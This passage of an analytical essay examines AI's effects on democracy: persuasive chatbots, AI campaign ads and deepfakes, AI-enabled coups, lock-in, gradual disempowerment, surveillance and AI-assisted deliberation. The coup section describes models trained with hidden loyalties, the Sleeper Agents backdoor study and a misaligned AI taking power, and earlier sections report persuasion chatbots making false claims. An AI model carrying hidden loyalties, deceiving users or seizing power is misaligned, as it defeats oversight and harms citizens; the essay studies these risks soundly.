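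Voters won't force companies to make their AI more accurate, because they can't tell true claims from false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners were hardly more likely to feel that a speaker had lied when more of the speaker's claims were false. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This could harm public debate even if no election result changed, since people would leave these conversations worse informed while believing they were better informed.

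In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts.

### From a paid survey to a real campaign

In these experiments, researchers paid volunteers for their attention. The typical political conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. A campaign can't easily get that much time from someone who dislikes its candidate, and Rand says that getting people to engage with a bot at all is a high bar. Outside the experiments, voters also hear from the other side, their friends and the news, while a participant hears one argument without interruption.

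The number of votes a campaign can gain from a chatbot depends heavily on how many people use it. Suppose a campaign in a state with a million voters gets one in a hundred, or 10,000 people, to talk to its chatbot. If one in 25 of them then switches to its candidate, which is a generous reading of the American experiment, the campaign gains 400 votes. If two-thirds of the effect fades within a month, it keeps about 130. If half the state's voters had such conversations, it would keep about 6,700, enough to decide many close elections. But the opposing campaign could cancel out much of the gain with its own chatbot.

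This partly vindicates the sceptics. Persuasive AI, like misinformation, needs an audience, and few people want to spend 15 minutes arguing with a campaign's software. Yet their argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because hundreds of millions of people now choose to talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the chatbots could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

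The experiments tested models instructed to persuade, and a chatbot answering an ordinary question about a tax proposal may have much less effect. The ability to persuade can also do good. Rand and colleagues have found that arguments from AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and other researchers hope that AI could help citizens deliberate.

### The midterms of November 2026

The November 2026 elections for the US Congress and many state offices produced far more AI advertising than persuasion by chatbot. The Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group that tracks political advertising, counted a rapidly growing number of advertisements made or altered with AI. It identified them from labels, news reports and signs of AI that its staff spotted.

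| When | Advertisements found | Money behind them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | – | More than $137 million |
| After the vote | – | At least $187 million |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figure comes from Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026), and the final figure from KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

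These figures estimate what it cost to run the advertisements, not how much campaigns spent on AI, so an expensive television spot counts in full even if AI only altered part of it. They are also certainly too low. Michael Franz, who helps direct the Wesleyan Media Project, explained in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team could catch an obvious deepfake, such as one of a candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but would miss subtler uses. Some of the growth may reflect closer attention from journalists.

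In September, 69% of the advertisements the project had found carried no notice that AI had helped to make them. These accounted for 78% of the spending. No federal rule requires a notice. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, but not all of these laws require a label.

Republicans used AI much more than Democrats. By the end, over 90% of the money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost. Political analysts and strategists told KPBS that the advertisements hadn't made a memorable difference, partly because many were absurd. In Michigan, the former Republican congressman Mike Rogers released one in which left-wing politicians in Greek armour plotted inside a Trojan horse. In Los Angeles, a mayoral candidate appeared as Batman and cast his opponent as the Joker. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking that the advertisements he saw were clearly fake,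 but nothing else about them.

The Senate race in Texas shows why judging deepfakes by election results proves little, since by that measure they would seem to have worked in the primary and failed in the general election. In the Republican primary, an advertisement supporting Ken Paxton used AI to show his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. In the general election, Paxton's campaign and supporters released several deepfakes of the Democrat, James Talarico, and Paxton lost. One group posted six AI videos mocking Talarico, including one in which, PolitiFact reports, he appeared to call Jesus "a radical feminist".

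Paxton might have won the primary without the dancing, and he might have lost to Talarico by more without the deepfakes. Election results alone can't show whether the advertisements changed votes. Nor can the memories of strategists and voters, because an advertisement can leave a bad impression of a candidate after the viewer has forgotten it. A campaign could find out by showing an advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, and comparing the votes. Until someone does this, the most reasonable guess is that AI advertisements work about as well as other advertisements, which is not very well. AI makes them cheaper and quicker to produce, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that it makes them more convincing.

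Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI advertisements to be indistinguishable from traditional ones by 2028, and then to target individuals based on what they do online. He is probably right about the realism. The experiments on tailored messages give less reason to fear the targeting, although data about people's habits could help a campaign find the few undecided voters.

### Invented people

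Campaigns normally want voters to know whose side an advertisement is on, but a fake account works by hiding this. Many fake accounts together can make it seem that ordinary people have independently reached the same view. A swarm is a large group of such accounts that AI runs and coordinates. It would remove the need for a room full of people writing posts, which used to limit covert propaganda.

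In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped a related Iranian operation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write stories under their names. They tried to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. This was a clever way to reach people, since a real newspaper already has readers who trust it.

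An operation with seven invented journalists is not a swarm, and the publication of their stories doesn't show that they changed anyone's opinion. But OpenAI could detect this operation because the Iranians were using its service. It would have no such record of operators who ran a freely available model on their own computers, so the known cases are likely to be the more careless ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, but many of those posts may come from real people who used a chatbot to help express their own opinions. To show that swarms are damaging public debate, researchers would need to identify the accounts that don't belong to real people and find out whether those accounts changed what users believed, or what those users thought others believed. The sceptics' argument about demand is less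 reassuring about swarms, because people who would never seek out propaganda may still want to know what their neighbours think.

### Doubting genuine recordings

Deepfakes make it easier for dishonest politicians to deny real evidence, even when the deepfakes themselves fool no one. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Harris at an airport in Detroit was AI-generated. Many people there had taken their own pictures, so the claim was easy to disprove. It would be much harder to prove that a secret recording of a conversation between two people was real.

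Before the 2026 midterms, Josephine Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried voters would doubt what is real as well as fall for fakes. A University of California San Diego survey found that about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. This concern could make people more careful, or it could lead them to dismiss anything inconvenient. Researchers could test which happens by warning people about deepfakes and then showing them a mixture of genuine and fake recordings. The concern is healthy if the warnings help people tell the recordings apart, but the warnings add to the damage if they only make people more suspicious of both.

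Voters can't rely on chatbots to decide for them. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently argued against conspiracy theories about elections, such as claims of rigged voting machines. But most of them couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

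Mandatory labels would help voters who want to know whether an advertisement is real, but they wouldn't stop a politician from claiming that a genuine recording was faked by someone who left the label off.

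## Could AI bring lasting rule by a few?

Even the most brutal rulers have needed other people's help. They need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to depose Mikhail Gorbachev sent tanks into Moscow, but the troops never stormed the parliament building where the hardliners' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

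A ruler whose machines did all this work could ignore what people wanted. This could happen in at least three ways. A small group might use AI to seize power. People might gradually lose their influence as machines took over their work. Or governments might build a vast surveillance system to prevent a catastrophe and then never give it up.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives historical reasons to take the danger seriously. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. A government that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income, don't depend on their citizens in this way. Their rulers can use that income to keep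 the army and the elite loyal, and can be less responsive to everyone else.

But dependence on people explains only part of how governments behave. Stalin needed millions of workers and soldiers and still killed many of them. Norway has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. Courts, parties and habits can keep power shared after rulers stop needing to share it, though nobody knows for how long.

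### A coup without soldiers

In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) identify three developments that would make it easier for a few people to seize power, even in an established democracy.

The first is AI loyal to particular leaders. A president who orders the army to arrest the legislature relies on thousands of people who might refuse. If autonomous weapons and AI officials replaced those people and obeyed the president ahead of the law, nobody would be left to refuse. A government could openly defend this loyalty as the normal chain of command.

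The second is hidden loyalties. Someone senior at an AI company, or a hacker who broke into it, could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving them. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces might eventually buy systems with the same loyalty. The plotters wouldn't have to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions while other forces stayed out of the fight.

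The third development is exclusive access to powerful AI. The leaders of a company or government project might have systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and planning. They could run millions of copies to do the work of expert staff, without leaks or resignations in protest.

Experiments suggest that hidden loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023, and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed.

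Neither experiment involved anything as complicated as a coup, but the second suggests that outside auditors with enough access could find a hidden loyalty. A company head who had planted one would have good reason to deny them that access.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each development:

| Danger | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI loyal to leaders | Rules that AI must refuse to help with a coup; several suppliers of military AI; no single person in command of enough AI weapons to seize power |
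| Hidden loyalties | Audits by several independent groups; strong security against tampering |
| Exclusive access | Disclosure of what AI systems can do and how companies use computing power; access for several independent bodies; no single central AI project unless other risks make it necessary |

The rule about refusing is hard to apply because in many coups both sides claim to be defending the constitution, and the AI would have to decide who was right. If it decided wrongly, it could paralyse a lawful government. A leader who could retrain the AI could also remove the rule, so the rule would protect people only while someone else controlled the retraining.

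If several institutions have an AI system that is good at hacking, it is less likely to support a coup but more likely to reach a criminal. People who fear a coup therefore want powerful AI to be shared more widely, while people who fear terrorism want fewer people to have it.

A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that an attempted coup could easily help a misaligned AI take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI did hand power to them as instructed, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

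### How close is this?

Armies already use AI to help choose whom to kill. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported in *'Lavender'* (2024) that an Israeli system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the report is right, officers could still refuse a strike but had little time to do so. This is still far from an army that could turn on its own country without soldiers, and modern armies still need very large numbers of people.

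*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in the AI supercomputers studied rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States. Exclusive access to advanced AI is easier to imagine in such an industry than in one with thousands of equal competitors, though the leading companies are rivals and none has an army.

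An alliance between a company and a government would combine computing power with force. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes a "tech-industrial complex" in the United States that links a handful of corporations with investors, researchers and government agencies, and a similar development in China. Because of these links, rivalry between companies may offer less protection against rule by a few if one company becomes the government's main supplier, though the links are not evidence of a plot.

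### Could a dictatorship last forever?

Dictatorships have always ended eventually, or at least changed. A regime would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of collapse were about 0.7 in a million per year. If the risk were 1% per year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving a century.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could make extremely stable regimes possible. Past regimes have been vulnerable to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, social and technological change, and rebellion. AI could remove most of these weaknesses. A regime could store its founder's wishes digitally, with many copies to correct any errors, and use AI systems that don't age to interpret and enforce them. If these systems also did the work of the army and police, rebels would have no soldiers to win over.

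Foreign intervention is harder to rule out. A group that seized one country would still face the others, unless its AI gave it an overwhelming lead or the major powers agreed to protect the new order. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is technically feasible, not that anyone will build it.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists other developments that could have extremely persistent effects, including a global concentration of power, the first immortal beings and the widespread settlement of space. Its author thinks these are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, but isn't very confident that they will happen.

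Some people who take the idea seriously admit the case for it is thin. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky says one of the two weakest points in his argument about the importance of this century is the claim that societies could become stable for billions of years. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no detailed technical report supported it. Jess Riedel, whose informal notes he linked to, later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which fills much of that gap.

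A dictator would also find it as hard as anyone else to write goals that a superintelligence could follow forever without disaster, and instructions that can never change have to be right the first time. A cautious dictator might therefore keep the power to revise them, but this would make the regime less durable than an overconfident dictator's, because a successor or rival could change them too.

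### Losing power little by little

A coup is a single, visible event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls abrupt AI disasters like this "decisive" and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up. According to Jedlička, her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and rights violations. Together, these harms weaken society's ability to recover until society collapses irreversibly.

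*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in much the same way, with a critical event that finally triggers the catastrophe. It classes the danger as unintentional and caused by many AI systems together, so there might be no culprit to arrest or machine to switch off.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without a final crisis. They call this gradual disempowerment. The economy could be booming and public services could be excellent while people had less and less influence over either.

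The process begins in the economy. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies therefore serve ordinary people mainly because ordinary people have money, and most of them have money because their work is useful.

Companies that replaced their workers with AI would gain an advantage over those that didn't. Copies of an AI don't need rest or years of training, and their owners don't have to pay a minimum wage or social security contributions. People who expected machines to take a job would stop training for it, which would make the machines even more necessary.

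Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every job. This would make the process politically awkward to stop, because people would have the most power to object while they were still getting richer.

If the economy grows tenfold while workers' total income stays the same, their share of income falls from, say, 60% to 6%. They can buy as much as before, but companies earn most of their money elsewhere and have less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI companies then bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

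The state would change next. If most tax revenue came from AI, the government would have less reason to invest in its citizens or fear their anger. AI police could predict and prevent unrest and, unlike human police, would have no relatives among the protesters. Politicians might still officially make the decisions but rely on AI to recommend, write and explain laws. Citizens would keep voting, which they can do even in a country that no longer meets Dahl's conditions for a polyarchy.

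The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its own followers tended to disappear with them. AI can also create and pass on ideas, which could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about it online, their descriptions became training material for later models, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak, because Sydney spread largely through people who found it fascinating.

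Each of these changes might be reversible if it happened alone. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, as Musk imagines. But people who had once supported the state with their taxes would then depend on it for food and rent, and the government could threaten to stop the payments. This income would prevent poverty but wouldn't restore people's bargaining power. Widespread ownership of AI companies would probably protect people better, though a state that didn't need its citizens could also take their shares.

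In this scenario, the owners of AI and the officials who command it would probably gain power first. But if they kept delegating decisions to AI, they could eventually lose control along with everyone else, so the scenario may not end in rule by a few.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios are unrealistic because the people in them are too passive. He objects that Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's versions both include feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the decline. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back.

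The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees something similar beginning now, with hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data and strikes by Hollywood writers. He expects politics to divide between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost out because of it. The second group could include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

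He also doubts that the change would be global. The European Union regulates markets heavily and protects workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of technology, and the United States leaves companies much freer. If these differences persist, one region might go wrong, but others could still see its mistake and avoid it.

Jedlička goes further and suggests that the greatest upheaval might come before the technology arrives. People who expect superintelligence could riot, pass laws or start a war over it, and so change or prevent it. He calls this a "social singularity". The idea is a useful warning against extending today's trends in a straight line, but it is hard to test because he allows that AI could advance, stall or divide the world afterwards.

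Jedlička's objection makes it less likely that people would lose power without a struggle, but they could still lose the struggle, as the Luddites did. He himself says that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt began.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, that people would notice and coordinate. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion. Their premise also suggests a stronger answer, which is that employers lose nothing when workers they don't need go on strike. The writers' strike of 2023 won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed writers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before many people have lost enough to join it.

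Governments can also use AI against people who resist them. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition technology. Local authorities bought more after unrest, and places that had bought more later had fewer protests in weather that would normally have encouraged them. This is among the best evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government keep control. But the Chinese state was powerful before it had this technology, so the study doesn't show that AI could turn a healthy democracy into a dictatorship.

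The economic part of the process shows little sign yet of being far advanced. AI assists with at most 3.5% of American working hours, according to figures Narayanan cites, so the country still depends on its workers. To detect a change early, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create themselves. The loss would become permanent if people could no longer strike, withhold taxes, vote effectively or revolt, so the most worrying sign would be a decline in several of these powers at once.

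### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom's third route starts from the opposite fear, that individuals and states have too much freedom to destroy things. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has drawn one yet, but a technology can't be uninvented.

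Nuclear weapons show how this could happen. They require rare materials and large factories, so only states have built them. Physicists didn't choose to make them this hard to build, and couldn't have known they would be before doing the research. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make an equally powerful bomb at home from common materials. Cities would probably not last long in that world, even if almost everyone wanted them to.

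The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines this condition by three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
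- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict.
- People have a wide variety of motives. Many are mainly self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He distinguishes four ways a technology might cause it.

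| Type | Bostrom's label | How the damage happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A weapon is so destructive and easy to make that a few malicious people are enough |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it, for example by attacking before a rival does |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people have reason to do something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating |
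| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off by accident |

The case for surveillance is strongest for the first type. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, 8,000 people in a world of eight billion would do so. Police who stopped 99% of them would miss 80. Even if police stopped 99.99%, at least one attack would be more likely than not. Ordinary policing, which mostly punishes people after a crime, would be nearly useless.

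Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better preventive policing, and effective global governance. He doubts the first two could go far enough on their own, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Preventive policing would address the first type of vulnerability, and global governance would address both dangerous competition between states and shared problems like a worse form of global warming.

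Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn makes it look more random than it is. Scientists can often see roughly where a line of research leads, and can sometimes stop before they reach a dangerous result. This weakens his vulnerable world hypothesis a little, but other laboratories can continue when one stops, and some dangers become clear only after the discovery is made.

### The high-tech panopticon

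The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon in the eighteenth century as a prison where one unseen guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that, at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

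The device's name suggests that Bostrom means the idea to make readers uneasy. He argues that greater powers of surveillance and global governance would protect against many possible vulnerabilities, but he accepts that other considerations may outweigh this benefit, and he doesn't recommend building the panopticon now. He isn't certain that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that oppressive governments could abuse surveillance and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured that government, it might never allow anyone to try a better system. He also accepts that building the means of total control is dangerous even if nobody intends to use them.

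Critics have sometimes missed these qualifications. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, originally attacked the plan as if Bostrom had offered it as a cure for everything. A reader objected that Bostrom discusses the drawbacks and would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk. The author admitted being "a little sloppy" with the wording.

Even with the qualifications, the remedy could be worse by Bostrom's own standards than the disaster it is meant to prevent. In his 2002 table, a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would normally count as endurable, because survivors could rebuild, while a permanent global tyranny could be existential.

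Suppose the chance of devastation without surveillance is 20%, and humanity would fail to recover in one case out of ten, making the existential risk 2%. If a panopticon prevented every such disaster but carried a 3% chance of permanent tyranny, it would save many lives on average but raise existential risk from 2% to 3%. Nobody knows the real figures, but anyone who supports surveillance on existential grounds has to compare the risk of permanent tyranny with the 2% risk that humanity never recovers, not with the 20% risk of devastation.

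Global surveillance would also be unusually hard to end. Once people knew how to make a cheap doomsday weapon, that knowledge would persist, so the authorities could always argue, perhaps correctly, that ending surveillance would be suicidal. A system designed to detect secret groups before they acted could also detect a movement for democracy, which begins as a small group of people who meet and make plans. Under a single world government, such a movement would have no foreign country to shelter in.

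Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the information. This would make it harder for one official to abuse the system. It would offer less protection against a government that controlled all the bodies, and very little if AI had replaced the officials who might have refused to cooperate. A narrower system that watched dangerous laboratories and materials would be safer for democracy, but it would work only if the black ball required something easy to watch.

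Governments have already used much weaker systems to watch for far more than mass murder. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined an app that police used in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. It relied on large numbers of officials to visit homes, enter information and question people, but more capable AI could eventually do this work without them.

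## Could AI make democracy work better?

A government that watches its citizens constantly can still know little about what they want. Democracies have a milder form of this problem, because an election shows who won but not what voters would accept on pensions, housing or asylum.

Optimists hope AI can reduce three weaknesses of democracy: officials can listen properly to only a few citizens at a time, careful discussion takes a lot of time and money, and officials and voters often lack information. Amodei has broad hopes for AI and democracy, but researchers have mostly tested the narrower idea that AI can help people find common ground.

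Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss a public question, take many hours and include few people, so help from AI might be useful. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, about how the county should use AI. Forty residents met over three weekends, for a combined total of over 1,000 hours, or about 25 each. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county has more than 800,000 people, so only about one in 20,000 took part.

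Democracies want mass participation, equal influence and thoughtful discussion, but usually have to give up one to get the other two. The political scientist James Fishkin calls this a trilemma. Elections offer mass participation and equal influence, while an assembly offers equal influence and thoughtful discussion. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could make the trade-off less severe.

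### The Habermas Machine

Their main example is a system built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could discuss a question under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group of about five people uses it to discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

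1. Each person spends five minutes writing a short opinion in private.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and selects the winner. Its counting method stops similar drafts from splitting the vote.
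5. The system repeats this to produce several statements, and the real people rank them.
6. Each person privately criticises the winning statement, and the system drafts revised versions that take the criticisms into account.
7. The group ranks the revisions, then chooses between the best one and the original winner.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

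The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose a member of each to act as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This lead is modest, and the mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine can beat a professional. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer and no better at including the minority's view.

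The criticism stage seems to have helped. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together. Within a group, the larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge.

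This effect may not require AI. Participants converged in much the same way when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from a good compromise, whether a person or an AI writes it.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers measured opinions soon after the discussions, so the changes may have faded later, as most of the effect of persuasive chatbots did.

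### What later research found

No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators, and research on related systems is mixed. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which participants in online discussions rated an automated moderator as highly as human ones on several measures. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charity, some with an AI facilitator and some without. Average satisfaction was the same in both conditions, and the groups without AI felt very slightly more heard. That facilitator joined a live conversation rather than drafting a statement, but the result suggests that AI help may not always improve a discussion.

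A more basic objection is that people can like a statement without having reasoned together. They may rank it highly because it is vague enough to suit everyone. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, recommends a different test, the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used in real assemblies. Participants rate a list of arguments and values, and rank several policies. For every pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their policy rankings are, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The index is then:

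DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two similarities

Suppose two people's ratings have a similarity of 0.7, but their policy rankings have a similarity of only 0.3. The gap is 0.4, so the pair scores 0.2. If discussion helps them see that their shared values favour similar policies, and the similarity of their rankings rises to 0.6, they score 0.8. Two people who disagree about everything can also score well, because their different values explain their different policy rankings. Discussion can therefore raise the index by helping people understand a disagreement as well as by resolving it.

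In twelve real citizens' assemblies, the index rose by an average of 0.099. Flechtner argues that rankings can't show whether the participants understood each other better, but doesn't claim that the Habermas Machine's results are wrong. Measuring the index before and after people used the machine would help show whether their mutual understanding had improved.

### What governments have tried

Taiwan is the best-known example of digital consultation. In 2015 its vTaiwan project used a program called Polis to consult people on how to regulate Uber. Participants post short comments and vote on other people's, but can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights comments that are popular across the groups. The government later adopted rules that drew on the points of agreement, such as requiring insurance and proper licences.

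In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry wanted to stop fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of famous people. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers to reflect the population. They met in small online rooms with an automated moderator, and strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers and share responsibility for victims' losses. The legislature passed a law with both measures that summer. This is an encouraging example of a consultation followed by action. But almost everyone opposes fraud, so the legislature might have passed a similar law anyway.

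In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the next 25 years of local development. They contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. AI helped organise the results, which went to the people drawing up the long-term plan. The results could influence the plan but weren't binding.

Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers cases from 22 countries. In Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a consultation on Polis. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool halved the time it took to analyse consultation responses. These are gains in participation and staff time, but neither figure shows that officials made better decisions.

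The London borough of Camden is trying to combine a large consultation with a small assembly. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Forty-one of them then discussed adult social care in three online sessions, and the organisers took their ideas back to the wider public. Demos, a think tank that runs the trial with the council and others, described it before the residents had reached their final conclusions. Participants liked the sessions, but several said they would have preferred to see each other during the audio-only discussions. This counts slightly against the Habermas Machine, in which participants don't meet at all.

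### Can people trust a machine's summary?

A summary can change the result of a consultation by leaving things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had several language models summarise them. The summaries tended to give too little space to minority views, and they also varied with the order in which a model received the opinions.

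The Habermas Machine did better in small groups. Minorities made up 29% of people in the groups that disagreed, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the criticism stage, that weight rose to 36%. But a busy council is more likely to paste its responses into an ordinary chatbot than to hold a simulated election, so the less reassuring result may be the better guide to everyday use.

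Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the system's predictions about their preferences so that they can correct them. They also emphasise that the statement is only a proposal, which participants can criticise or reject. This is a good answer for a group of five, but it is less convincing for a consultation with thousands of responses, because nobody can easily check that the summary reflects them all.

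For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the tables' statements in ten clusters, and then combine the clusters. People could check the statements at each stage. But a view held by one resident in ten would have about one supporter per table. If most tables left it out, it would disappear before the second stage, even though 100 people held it.

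### Who controls the model?

Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions has some power over what the public appears to want. A company could change its software and shift the summaries without residents noticing. The risks Bertelsmann Stiftung lists include dependence on companies' closed systems, biased data and public bodies' lack of expertise.

In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI magnifies the power of the people who use it, so it can help democrats and authoritarians alike. It could help a candidate with little money run a campaign, a legislator analyse a complicated bill, or a citizen deal with a government office. The same tools could help lobbyists hide favours in legislation or officials deny benefits on a large scale. Schneier and Sanders want people to resist harmful uses and governments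 to support public AI models as an alternative to those of big companies.

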